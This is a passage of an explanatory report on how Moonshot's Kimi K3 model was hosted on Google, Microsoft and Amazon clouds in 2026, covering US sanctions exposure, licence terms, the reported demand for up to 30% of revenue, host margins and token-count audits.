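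American clouds already host models from a Chinese company on the list. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, and thirteen months later Amazon added two of Zhipu's GLM models to Bedrock. Google has also offered GLM models. These examples do not show whether Amazon or Google pays Zhipu for the models. They are a precedent against Axios's claim in July that listing Chinese AI companies would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. The bureau's guidance does not support that claim either.

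### What blocking sanctions forbid

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers blocking sanctions. Under these sanctions, Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to the blocked party and may not deal with that party without OFAC's permission.

On 19 October 2026 the US government blocked five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law against the theft of trade secrets. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the restrictions on three venture funds: a ban on all transactions with them except the importation of goods, a ban on bank payments in which they have any interest, and a ban on Americans investing in their shares. Similar terms would hit both Moonshot's planned stock-market listing and its income from American clouds.

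The government would first have to choose a legal basis. The 2022 law is an obvious candidate, but nobody has settled whether a model's answers count as trade secrets when Anthropic sells them to customers. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* reported that the Treasury and the State Department first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen hacking tools. Those tools were much closer to ordinary trade secrets.

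The Treasury relied on an older order against cyberattacks, Executive Order 13694, in the same case. Just Security says that order might cover distillation through fraudulent accounts, but favours a new, specific order under the president's emergency economic powers. It recommends adding the companies to the Entity List first and blocking them only if they do not change their behaviour. The main risk it identifies is that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths that American industry cannot easily replace.

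Blocking is also harder to avoid than being put on the Entity List. It automatically covers companies at least half owned by the blocked party, so a cloud provider could not pay a Moonshot subsidiary instead. The Commerce Department has a similar rule for that list, but the US suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

### Why the payment matters more than the download

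Amazon can download the weights once and doesn't have to send Moonshot anything afterward. But a revenue share creates a new debt to Moonshot every time a customer uses the model, payable every month or quarter.

If customers spent $1 million on K3 through Bedrock in one month and Amazon had agreed to pay Moonshot 30%, Amazon would owe Moonshot $300,000. Amazon could still send that money if the Commerce Department listed Moonshot during the month, but not if the Treasury blocked the company. After a Treasury block, Amazon would normally have to put money it already owed into a frozen account, and it would need OFAC's permission to keep selling K3 under the contract.

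| What the American cloud does | If Moonshot is on the Entity List | If Moonshot is under blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs K2 Thinking, which requires no payment | Allowed | Unclear, with good arguments for the host |
| Sells K3 under a revenue-share contract | Allowed | Forbidden without OFAC's permission |
| Pays Moonshot its share | Allowed, with caution | Forbidden without OFAC's permission |
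| Sends Moonshot controlled chips or software | Needs an export licence, often refused | Forbidden without OFAC's permission |

K2 Thinking is in a better position because its free licence lets a company host it without paying or signing anything. But Moonshot still holds the copyright, which may count as property, so a cautious company might take the model down anyway.

If sanctions prevented a large host from carrying out the separate agreement that the K3 licence requires, the host would probably lose its permission to sell the model and have to withdraw it. Keeping the model file and stopping the payments would not avoid this. A host small enough to be exempt would be in a position closer to that of a K2 Thinking host.

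Customers that had built software on K3 through Bedrock would also need another model or host, though they might have some time to switch. When OFAC blocked the five entities in October, it also issued a general licence that let companies wind down some existing dealings. A careful host would still want a contract that let it stop paying Moonshot and selling K3 at once if the government sanctioned the company.

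### Moonshot's legal status in December 2026

Before K3, the administration had shown that it might hold back a listing for political reasons. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. The committee that makes these decisions includes officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and sometimes the Treasury.

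Washington used both tools in the autumn, but not against Moonshot. The five entities it blocked on 19 October were connected to Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom a US jury had convicted of stealing AI secrets from Google, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog. The case concerned thousands of pages of confidential documents, not distillation.

The Commerce Department then added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, in a rule dated 25 November. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) names all seven, including the Singapore company Megaspeed and its Thai affiliate. The department cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Kratsios's allegation also involves Thailand, but no public evidence connects Megaspeed to Moonshot. Moonshot is not among the seven, so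 in early December an American cloud provider could still lawfully sign a contract with Moonshot and pay it.

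## July and August 2026: how Kimi K3 ran on American clouds before the talks were reported

Customers of Google, Microsoft and Amazon could use K3 by 30 July 2026, three days after Moonshot published the weights. Google and Amazon rented out machines and explained how to install K3 on them, and Microsoft sold access to a copy that Fireworks AI ran, but none of the three cloud companies ran the model as its own service.

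In the table, a "large reseller" is a company that meets both tests in the K3 licence, for API sales and for group revenue.

| Cloud | Who ran K3 | What the customer paid for | Who needed a contract with Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | The customer | Machine time, paid to Google | A customer that was a large reseller; unclear for Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Fireworks | Use of the model, billed by Microsoft | Fireworks, if above the threshold; probably not Microsoft |
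| Amazon Web Services | The customer | Reserved machines, paid to Amazon | A customer that was a large reseller; probably not Amazon |

### Google's template and recipes

Google had instructions for running Kimi K3 ready on the day the weights came out. The quickest route was a one-click template in Model Garden, which set up the machines and software and gave the customer an endpoint, an address where the customer's programs could send requests. Engineers who wanted more control could follow written recipes. In the recipe for B200 servers, the customer downloads the weights from Hugging Face and copies them into storage rented from Google. Google earns money from the machines and the storage, and the public licence gives Moonshot no share of it.

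Google's recipe for running K3 includes a small draft model, made by RadixArk, that proposes tokens for K3 to check. Umans, the small host that served K3 without a partner deal, tried the same draft model on the same kind of servers. With eight sessions running at once, the draft model cut output by 27%, because K3 checked eight positions for every 1.2 tokens it kept. Drafting helps a single user when the chips would otherwise sit idle, but a company that follows the recipe and serves many users at once might do better to turn it off.

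Google Cloud warned customers that K3 came with "specific license terms and restrictions" and told them to make sure they complied. It was unclear whether the licence also required Google to sign a contract for its template.

Moonshot seems to have had no objection to Google hosting K3. Google thanked Moonshot and RadixArk for their "close collaboration and partnership", so Moonshot had helped with the launch, though Google mentioned no contract or payment. Moonshot also had a practical reason to help, because customers who ran K3 on Google's machines didn't use Moonshot's. Moonshot was so short of computing power that it had paused new sign-ups after announcing K3, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*.

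### Microsoft's listing through Fireworks

Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, lists Moonshot as the model's author, Fireworks as its publisher and "Fireworks infrastructure" as where it runs. TechNode reported the listing on 30 July. The entry repeats the warning from the Fireworks version of K2 Thinking that customer data leaves Microsoft's systems.

This was a step back from how Microsoft had treated earlier Kimi models. Its catalogue page *Moonshot AI*, which predates K3, lists K2 Thinking and K2.5 under Moonshot's name, and Microsoft had hosted K2 Thinking itself. The most likely reason for the change is that Microsoft needed a contract to host K3 itself.

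Selling K3 through Fireworks largely avoided that problem, because relaying requests to another host does not count as a model service. But Microsoft also runs other models as a service, so the clause still applies to it, and it would have to argue that Fireworks, not Microsoft, was using K3. Microsoft would be safer if Fireworks were one of Moonshot's "certified inference partners".

Fireworks itself probably needed a contract, since it runs K3 for paying customers and is unlikely to be under the revenue threshold. Its launch post, *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, mentions neither certification nor any terms with Moonshot. The company had prepared early. The model page of Fireworks AI (2026) shows that its K3 record was created on 19 July, eight days before the weights were public.

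The split of customer payments between Microsoft and Fireworks is not public. If Fireworks owed Moonshot a percentage, some of what Microsoft's customers spent on K3 was already going to Moonshot in August, even though Microsoft and Moonshot had no contract.

### Amazon's guide to running K3

By 30 July, AWS engineers had published a guide to running K3 on Amazon's machines. HKU SPACE, the University of Hong Kong's continuing-education school, reposted it as *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*. In the guide's setup, the customer reserves a server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips for a set period. Amazon's software then downloads the weights from Hugging Face, starts the program that runs them and opens an endpoint. Customers who want less automation can build much the same system on Amazon's general service for running software across many machines.

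The guide does not mention Bedrock. It also omits the licence, which Google's instructions mention, so a customer planning to resell K3 would have to find the contract clause on its own. Amazon was mostly renting out hardware, so it has a good argument that it needed no contract. A follow-up guide, HKU SPACE's *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM*, covers a large Alibaba model in the same way.

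Amazon's choice of machine made a large difference to the cost. Umans sent 16 prompts at once, each of 8,192 tokens, to one B300 server and to a pair of B200 servers like those in Google's recipe. The single server produced 552 output tokens per second and the pair 368, or three times as much per chip. Umans put the rental price of a B300 at about 1.4 times that of a B200, so a token cost less than half as much on the newer chip. (Google recommended a different, more tightly connected system over its B200 servers, and Umans did not test that one.)

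At Moonshot's list prices, an hour of that work on the B300 server would cost about $79, or just under $10 per chip. Lambda's earlier test on B200 servers gave a break-even rent of only $1.81 per chip. A company that could keep a B300 server full day and night therefore had a fair chance of beating Moonshot's price. Umans had emptied its caches before each run, though, so the $79 figure counts all input at Moonshot's full rate, without its discount for repeated text.

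Umans ran its own service on machines rented from Amazon. It opened K3 to all its customers on 1 August and charged the same price as Moonshot, $15 per million output tokens, but Moonshot received nothing.

### What smaller hosts had agreed to

Moonshot had signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller cloud platforms by late August, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). The sources did not name the platforms or give the terms. The only revenue-sharing partner Reuters could name was Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services provider, which had said in July that it would share revenue with Moonshot but did not give the proportion.

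Among American hosts, Together AI (2026) was the most open about its relationship. On 29 July it announced a "strategic partnership" under which it would offer K3 and every later open-weight model from Moonshot on the day of release. It said Moonshot had validated the quality of its K3 service. The announcement leaves out money, but one of its promises suggests that the deal went beyond technical help. Customers who train their own versions of Kimi models on Together's service may drop the attribution that the licence requires. Only Moonshot can waive that duty, either in a contract or through the exemption for certified partners. (Together calls the licence "the MIT license", which K3's is not, so it may have had the older models in mind.)

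Other hosts disclosed less. In *Under the Hood*, Dieu and Murthy (2026) thanked Moonshot for helping DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, offer K3 on the first day. They wrote that DigitalOcean had checked its installation against Moonshot's own benchmarks. This is evidence that the companies' engineers cooperated, but DigitalOcean could have received that help with or without paying Moonshot.

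The best evidence that Fireworks shared revenue with Moonshot comes from Umans, a competitor. Umans wrote that AI developers now make arrangements with selected hosts before a release, naming Fireworks and Baseten, and that these hosts carry the first day's traffic "under a revenue-sharing arrangement". Umans was not part of the programme it described and may have been repeating what people in the business assumed. The claim is still plausible, because the licence required large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which had little reason to grant one without payment.

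Newsquawk's *Moonshot AI is said to be asking partners for revenue share*, a market-news item from early August, put the share Moonshot requested at up to 30%. Smaller hosts may have agreed to a lower share.

### The end of Kimi K2 Thinking on Google

While Google was helping customers install K3, it was preparing to shut down the only Moonshot model it is known to have run itself. On 21 July it announced that its managed API for K2 Thinking would close on 21 October, after a little over eleven months of service. The timing of the announcement may seem suspicious, because Bessent threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions the same day and Kratsios accused Moonshot by name the next day.

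The rest of the announcement suggests that the closure was routine. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list K2 Thinking among 16 endpoints due to close at the same time. Twelve were for Chinese models and four were for American ones: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Meta's Llama 3.3 and two small Microsoft models used in text search. The Chinese share is high, but Chinese developers had also released many of the open models that clouds wanted to host. Without knowing the Chinese share of Google's whole catalogue, one cannot tell whether Google singled out Chinese models.

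Google was also retiring non-Chinese models. On 8 July it gave users of Grok 4.1, from Elon Musk's company xAI, 43 days to move to another model, compared with the 92 days it gave users of K2 Thinking. Google Cloud also recommends ways for customers to keep running retired open models on machines they rent, which suggests that it wasn't trying to remove Chinese models from its cloud.

Google's later decisions are better evidence. It published the K3 instructions, including the thanks to Moonshot, five days after Kratsios accused Moonshot of theft. On 24 August it added a managed API for GLM 5.2, a model from Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. Zhipu had been on the Entity List since January 2025 and Moonshot was not on it, so Google was evidently not avoiding every Chinese developer in trouble with Washington. But its commitment to GLM 5.2 was small, because it released the model as a preview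 and promises to keep open models at that stage for only 45 days.

Google may still have been cautious about Moonshot in particular, since officials had accused it, not Zhipu, of distilling Fable. A template for K3 involved no payments to Moonshot that sanctions could interrupt, but a managed API probably would. If Google was holding back on a managed K3, either political risk or the price Moonshot wanted would explain it, and the catalogue does not show which.

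### The missing managed API

In late August, a business could not buy K3 from any of the three clouds as it had bought K2 Thinking, by the token from a service the cloud company ran itself. A company with a few hundred contracts to summarize each week had to reserve at least eight GPUs on Amazon, or 16 with Google's B200 recipe, and pay for them even when they were idle. On Microsoft's cloud it could avoid renting machines if its compliance department allowed Fireworks to process the documents. Fireworks had launched K3 with an endpoint that handled requests only in the United States and did not store them by default, but Microsoft's catalogue entry includes no such guarantee about location.

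The lack of a managed API was also a problem for Moonshot. Analysts told Reuters that few customers were likely to run a model of this size themselves, and those who did paid Moonshot nothing. A managed API would bring in the many businesses that wanted K3 in small amounts, and Moonshot could ask for a share of their spending. Google's release notes still listed no managed K3 on 9 September, and Amazon added the model to Bedrock only after the talks became public.

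## 26 August 2026: the reported talks and the demand for up to 30% of revenue

Three people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google that would let them host K3. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from "K3-related services" on their clouds. The people, who asked for anonymity because the talks were private, said the discussions were at an early stage and might not lead to an agreement.

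Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, and Microsoft, Google and AWS declined to comment. The account of the talks and the 30% figure therefore rests on three anonymous sources, though the figure matched terms that Moonshot had reportedly outlined to other major users of K3. Only one of them said that the parties had yet to settle how to split the revenue, what data Moonshot could have, and how to audit token use.

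The 30% figure had already appeared on 7 August in Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*, a reprint of a Reuters story. Two people told Reuters that Moonshot's partners had to share revenue, and one put the share at up to 30%. The same people may have spoken to Reuters again later in the month, so the two stories are not necessarily independent.

In the earlier story, Paddy Srinivasan, the chief executive of DigitalOcean, confirmed that his company had a commercial agreement with Moonshot but would not discuss its terms. He said hosts pay developers like Moonshot for help tuning the installation and for early access to the next model. Lin Qiao, who runs Fireworks, declined to discuss her company's arrangements with Moonshot.

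"Up to 30%" could be an opening demand or the top of a scale on which some hosts pay less. Reuters did not report a minimum, an upfront fee, a contract length or any counter-offer.

### What 30% does to a host's margin

A share of revenue amounts to a much larger share of profit. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $100 million for K3 in a year, and running the model costs the company $60 million. That leaves $40 million before any payment to Moonshot. A 30% revenue share would give Moonshot $30 million, three quarters of that profit, and leave the company with $10 million.

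The table shows the host's margin on the same $100 million at other costs. The 15% column is an example of a lower rate the parties might have agreed on.

| Cost of running K3 | Margin with no share | Margin with a 15% share | Margin with a 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $60 million | $45 million | $30 million |
| $60 million | $40 million | $25 million | $10 million |
| $70 million | $30 million | $15 million | $0 |
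| $80 million | $20 million | $5 million | –$10 million |

If Moonshot takes 30% of revenue, the host breaks even when its costs reach 70% of revenue. Above that, the host loses money on every sale while Moonshot still collects its full percentage. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* (2026) made a similar point, that the clouds would still have to provide the infrastructure and reach the customers.

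The host could try to pass the share on to its customers, but it would have to raise its prices by about 43%, because Moonshot would also take 30% of the increase. To have $100 million left after paying Moonshot, the host would have to collect $142.9 million ($100 million divided by 0.7). It would then pay Moonshot $42.9 million and restore its own margin to $40 million, but that would be only 28% of the larger revenue. To earn a margin of 40%, it would have to double its prices. Both calculations assume that customers keep buying the same amount.

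If a cloud company passed on the whole of a 30% share to customers, K3's price would rise 43% from Moonshot's list prices, from $3 to $4.29 per million input tokens and from $15 to $21.43 per million output tokens. Customers would have little reason to pay that when they could buy the same model from Moonshot or a smaller host at the old price. They could also use Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, a model of similar size that cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens outside China (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Summarizing a 10,000-token contract in 2,000 tokens would cost 3.2 cents at Alibaba's prices, 6 cents at Moonshot's and 8.6 cents after the 43% increase. The cloud companies would therefore probably have had to pay most of a 30% share out of their own margins.

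### The same sum with K3's prices and costs

The margin available to share depends on what K3 costs to run. *Kimi* (2026), an analysis by the venture investor Wing VC, estimated that companies serving open models earn a gross margin of 40 to 45%. Giving up 30% of revenue would leave them 10 to 15%, about the same as in the $60 million example.

Measurements of K3 itself suggest a larger margin. The research firm SemiAnalysis replays real coding sessions on different chips and divides the cost of the chips by the number of tokens they process. Its *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* reported that, on a server with NVIDIA's B300 chips, K3 cost $0.11 per million tokens when each user received 57 tokens per second. At 154 tokens per second, it cost $0.30 because the server could handle fewer users at once.

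These figures are not comparable with a price of $15. SemiAnalysis labels its costs as "normalized by output tokens", but that cannot mean that a million output tokens cost 11 cents. At 57 tokens per second per session, the server was handling about nine sessions, which together produce at most 1.8 million output tokens an hour. Its eight B300 chips cost their owner about $18 an hour on SemiAnalysis' figures, so a million output tokens cost almost $10. The 11-cent figure only makes sense if it covers tokens of every kind, most of them stored input that the server did not have to process again.

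The price therefore has to be an average over all tokens too. If one token in a hundred is output and the host has already stored 90% of the input, a million tokens bring in about $0.71 at Moonshot AI's list prices, which include $0.30 per million tokens of stored input. A 30% share of that is $0.21.

| Chips | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Left with no share | Left with a 30% share |
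|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 57 | $0.08 | $0.63 | $0.42 |
| B300 | 57 | $0.11 | $0.60 | $0.39 |
| B300 | 154 | $0.30 | $0.41 | $0.20 |
| GB200 | 150 | $0.41 | $0.30 | $0.09 |

On a busy B300 server, a 30% share would cut the host's margin from 84% of revenue to 54%, which is still a good business. But the margin depends heavily on speed and hardware. In SemiAnalysis' comparison of the GB200 and the GB300, a 30% share would take more than two thirds of what is left after costs on the GB200. On the older H200, SemiAnalysis put the cost at $4.85 per million tokens, almost seven times what the customer pays. That test ran about one session at a time, so the cost might be lower on a busier server.

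Umans' test on a B300 server, which used no stored input, supports the same conclusion. An hour of the server's output was worth about $79 at Moonshot's prices. Subtracting $18 for the chips leaves $61, or $37 after a 30% revenue share.

All of these are best cases. SemiAnalysis uses the costs of a large cloud company that owns its chips, and a host that rents them pays more. The calculation also leaves out sales staff, customer support and the hours when nobody sends a request. A B300 host in this example breaks even if its chips are busy about 16% of the time with no revenue share, or about 22% with a 30% share.

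DeepSeek's accounts suggest that margins this large exist in practice. Its API business had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Information, as cited in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). DeepSeek sells its own models, so it owes no one a share of the revenue. Wing VC's lower estimate covers open models in general, and hosts often undercut each other on models they can sell freely, but most K3 hosts were charging Moonshot's full price in August. As long as that price held, Amazon or Microsoft could probably have paid Moonshot 30% of revenue and still made money on K3.

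### Which revenue counts

The percentage matters less if the parties disagree about what it applies to. For a specialist host that sells K3 by the token, revenue is easy to calculate. Large companies buy from Amazon and Microsoft through annual contracts with discounts, reserved capacity and several AI products in one package, as 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* pointed out. (腾讯科技 is the technology news site of Tencent, a Moonshot investor.)

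If the cloud company in the earlier example gives every customer a 20% discount, it collects $80 million for use worth $100 million at list price, while its costs remain $60 million. Under a contract that applies the 30% to what customers pay, the company owes Moonshot $24 million and loses $4 million. If the 30% applies to the list price instead, it owes $30 million and loses $10 million. Moonshot has reason to prefer the list price, because a cloud company might otherwise sell K3 very cheaply to win a customer's more profitable storage business.

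A company that sells products as a package can shift the discount from one product to another. Suppose a customer's order comes to $50 million at list price, including $5 million for K3, and the customer gets 10% off the total. If Amazon spreads the discount evenly, K3 brings in $4.5 million and Moonshot's 30% share is $1.35 million. If Amazon books the entire $5 million discount against K3, the model has no revenue on paper and Moonshot gets nothing. A contract would need to specify how discounts are allocated.

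Cloud providers also give promotional credits to customers, particularly start-ups. When a customer pays with credits, the host spends money on running K3 and receives no cash. A revenue share based on cash would give Moonshot nothing for that use, while one based on list price would make the host pay Moonshot for usage the host gave away. With reserved capacity, the customer pays a fixed fee for guaranteed speed whether or not it sends any requests, so the host can earn revenue from K3 without processing any tokens.

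It is unclear how much Moonshot contributed to versions of K3 that customers have trained further. Nolan wrote that the legal software company Harvey built a model called Tenet on K3 and reported that it beat both K3 and the leading American models on complex legal tasks. A company that built such a model on a rented service might pay for training, storage and machine time as well as tokens. The K3 licence covers such models but does not specify which of those payments Moonshot may share in.

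Some customers rent machines and install K3 themselves, as Google's and Amazon's instructions allowed. The phrase "K3-related services" in the Reuters report is broad enough to include that rent. But a charge on it would be hard for Moonshot to enforce, because customers could install the model without telling the cloud company what they were running.

Moonshot had already obtained a broad definition of revenue from one partner, Chinasoft. Their agreement covers token revenue and other income from the cooperation, according to the wording that 腾讯科技 quoted. Chinasoft installs and adapts software for its clients, so the other income could be considerable.

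### What Moonshot might see

Reuters' source did not specify which data the parties were discussing. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* describes data access as the provision most likely to decide the outcome, because business customers would want to know how much of their prompts and answers a Chinese company could see.

Because the host runs the model itself, any access for Moonshot would have to come from the contract, and it could take several forms:

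- Monthly totals of tokens and revenue, which Moonshot needs to calculate its share.
- Technical measurements, such as response times, error rates and the length of typical prompts, which would help engineers tune the model and the software that runs it.
- Customer names or spending by customer, which would tell Moonshot who its largest users are.
- Prompts and answers, which Moonshot could use to train its next model.

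Totals are fairly harmless, and a cloud company could provide the technical measurements as averages. Customer names are more sensitive, because Moonshot sells its own API and could use a list of the biggest K3 users on Amazon's cloud as sales leads. Prompts and answers would be the most valuable to Moonshot, because they would include real programming work by businesses. They would also be the hardest for a host to give up. Nolan says one reason businesses choose open-weight models is the assurance that their data will not train a competing product.

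### Counting tokens without reading them

A percentage contract also requires Moonshot to trust the host's figures because, as The Next Web observed, the host both counts the tokens and pays the share. If a host with $100 million in annual K3 sales failed to report 5% of them, Moonshot would lose $1.5 million at a 30% rate and might never notice.

Anyone with a text and K3's tokenizer, the public software that splits text into tokens, can count the tokens exactly. An auditor could recount a sample of requests, but would then have to read customers' contracts, source code or medical notes. Checking token use conflicts with customer privacy only in this kind of audit, which can be avoided.

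The host already records how many tokens each customer used, because it bills by them. An accounting firm could compare those records with the invoices and the payments received without reading any prompts, and give Moonshot only the total. The host could replace customers' names with numbers to keep them anonymous. Moonshot could also open a few ordinary accounts, buy a known quantity of tokens and check that the right amounts appear in the host's records. This would test whether the host counts tokens accurately, but it would not reveal whether the host had left out whole groups of customers, so the accountants would still need access to the full billing system.

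The count also has to distinguish between kinds of tokens. Suppose a customer sends 100 million input tokens, and the host has already stored 90 million of them. At Moonshot's prices, the customer pays $57. An auditor who multiplied the total by the list price of $3 per million tokens would get $300, more than five times the correct amount. Amazon's discounted and urgent requests would need separate totals too.

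None of this is technically difficult, and companies that license music or software run similar audits. But a large cloud has many more contracts, prices and regions to audit than Together or DigitalOcean. It also has more to lose if customers believe a Chinese developer is inspecting their accounts.

### How the demand compares with other deals

The Next Web described a 30% share for the developer as a reversal of the usual arrangement, in which the platform keeps a cut and the developer gets the rest. An app store has few costs for each sale, but a company hosting K3 has to pay for the chips out of its 70%, so the two splits are less different than they look.

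The American developer Meta had made similar deals before. It receives a percentage of the revenue of some companies that host its open-weight Llama models, according to a court filing in the copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta* that became public in March 2025. The filing did not include the percentage. Reuters reported only that a Moonshot deal could be the first big one between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud.

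According to press reports in 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI about 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft had also invested billions in OpenAI, so 20% was not an ordinary market rate. Still, Moonshot was asking for up to 30%, even though anyone could download its model.

Alibaba's plan was the closest parallel. Two people told Reuters in early August that the company would ask major users of Qwen3.8-Max for a share of their revenue, at a rate still under discussion. Until then, Alibaba had charged for its models on its own cloud and let others run most of its open models for free. Its new licence goes further than Moonshot's by also requiring large sellers of "AI work assistants", such as coding and office tools, to get a commercial licence, so Alibaba can charge the makers of finished products as well as hosts.

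Other Chinese developers asked for less, as the following comparison by 腾讯科技 shows.

| Model | What a large American host has to do |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Get a separate commercial licence |
| MiniMax's newer models | Get written permission above a revenue threshold |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Pass a security review if group revenue exceeds $10 billion |
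| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nothing beyond the standard MIT licence |
| Hy4 preview (Tencent) | Nothing beyond the standard Apache 2.0 licence |

The last two gave the clouds bargaining power. A cloud company that found 30% too expensive could offer DeepSeek V4 Pro and keep the whole margin. It would lose some quality, since K3 was the strongest open model in August, but that lead might not last. 腾讯科技 argued that 30% was the highest price a developer could ask while its model was strong, and that Moonshot's position would weaken once a rival matched K3 with lower costs or a looser licence. The clouds would therefore be better off with a short contract, while Moonshot would do better to sign quickly and for several years.

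### Why Moonshot wanted a deal

Moonshot did not have enough computing power to meet demand. Soon after releasing K2.5 early in the year, it had to lower API customers' tokens-per-minute limits. Some business clients offered prepaid spending commitments of tens of millions of dollars to secure priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). K3 made the shortage worse, and Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups in July.

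Moonshot also needed chips for research, and a chip being used to process customers' queries cannot train the next model at the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reported on the company's search for more chips.

A revenue share avoids this problem. If running K3 costs 60% of the price, Moonshot keeps $40 of every $100 it sells through its own API and has to find the chips. At a 30% share, it would receive $30 of every $100 a cloud company sells and need no chips. As long as chips limit Moonshot's own sales, that $30 is additional income, because Moonshot could not have served those customers itself.

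腾讯科技 calculated that if clouds outside China sold $1 billion of Kimi services a year, Moonshot would earn $200 million at an average share of 20% and $300 million at 30%. Kimi's total annualised revenue had only just passed $200 million at the end of April. At a 30% share, the clouds would have to sell about $670 million of K3 a year for Moonshot to earn that much from them, and nobody has published an estimate of how much they could sell.

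Moonshot's planned stock-market listing gave it another reason to pursue the talks. The Next Web argued that a company selling through Azure, AWS and Google Cloud can grow larger than one selling only to Chinese customers, which matters to investors considering a valuation of $30 billion. Income from three of the world's largest technology companies would look more dependable in a prospectus than chatbot subscriptions. But Interconnected warned that signing contracts with American companies would expose Moonshot to American law on a new scale.

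### What the clouds stood to gain

The Next Web wrote that customers kept asking for cheaper, capable models and would get K3 elsewhere if the cloud providers did not offer it. A business that moves its AI work to Together or Fireworks might later move other work too.

Business use of platforms that serve open and Chinese models was growing from a low level, according to data Nolan cited from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. Among businesses in the data that bought any AI, 4.5% paid for such a platform in January 2026 and 6.1% did by July. Anthropic had 43.5% of businesses and OpenAI 39.7%. Ramp's figures cover only its own customers, and the platforms also offer models from other countries. Moonshot did not publish K3's weights until 27 July, so the rise up to that month mostly reflects earlier models.

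Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found no sign yet that open models had reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. But Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic, and he concluded that businesses would not pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough. K3 suits that kind of buyer.

Some companies had begun to switch some of their work to Chinese models. One was Harvey, which had previously relied on American models. Nolan reported that another, Thomson Reuters, had built its own model on Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, a task it used to give to Claude. Joel Hron, its chief technology officer, said that companies do not always need larger and more expensive models to get useful results. These examples show that large professional firms will build on Chinese weights, but both companies trained the models further themselves. That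 makes them weaker evidence of demand for an unmodified K3 sold by the token, which is what a managed API would mainly offer.

The cloud companies had reasons for caution besides the price. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a customer who switches to K3 may be leaving a model in which the cloud company has a financial interest. Bessent had also threatened sanctions in July.

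### The July fall in cloud shares

Investors had at first treated K3 as bad news for the clouds, in the July sell-off. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, also likened that sell-off to the one DeepSeek had caused. Investors feared that if a cheap model was nearly as good as the best American ones, the huge sums American companies are spending on data centres might not pay off.

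*Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment*, from the investment research firm Morningstar, called the fall in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft shares misplaced. Morningstar left its estimates of what the shares were worth unchanged, at $433 for Alphabet, $280 for Amazon and $600 for Microsoft. It argued that customers use more inference when it gets cheaper, and that a business running only open models would still need a cloud to run them, store its data and control access.

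The argument is strongest for rented machines, because the cloud company earns the same whichever model the customer installs. For services sold by the token, the argument depends on how much demand grows. A customer that switches to a model at half the price has to use more than twice as many tokens before the cloud company's revenue rises. OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the cloud companies' biggest customers, and would need less computing power if they lost many of their own customers to K3. Kharazian's data showed no sign of that by July.

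Morningstar's analysts were less impressed by K3 than the market was. They suspected that developers of open-weight models tune them to score well on tests, and doubted that the US government would let Western companies concentrate their spending on Chinese models.

Wing VC went further than Morningstar and estimated how much the clouds might gain. It put the gross margins of closed-model developers on their APIs above 80%, about 35 percentage points higher than those of companies serving open models. It calculated that this gap would be worth about $90 billion a year in a 2030 inference market of roughly $250 billion, and that the money would move from model owners to the companies that supply computing power. The forecast assumes that open-model developers let hosts keep the margin. A 30% revenue share for Moonshot would take back most of those 35 points on every sale of K3.

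## August and September 2026: how Chinese state media and commentators presented the talks

Five days after the Reuters report, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times used the talks to argue that the American market had rejected Washington's view of Chinese AI. Its article, *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), appeared in English on the evening of 31 August, and People's Daily Online republished it the next morning. The republication is not independent confirmation, because both outlets belong to People's Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee.

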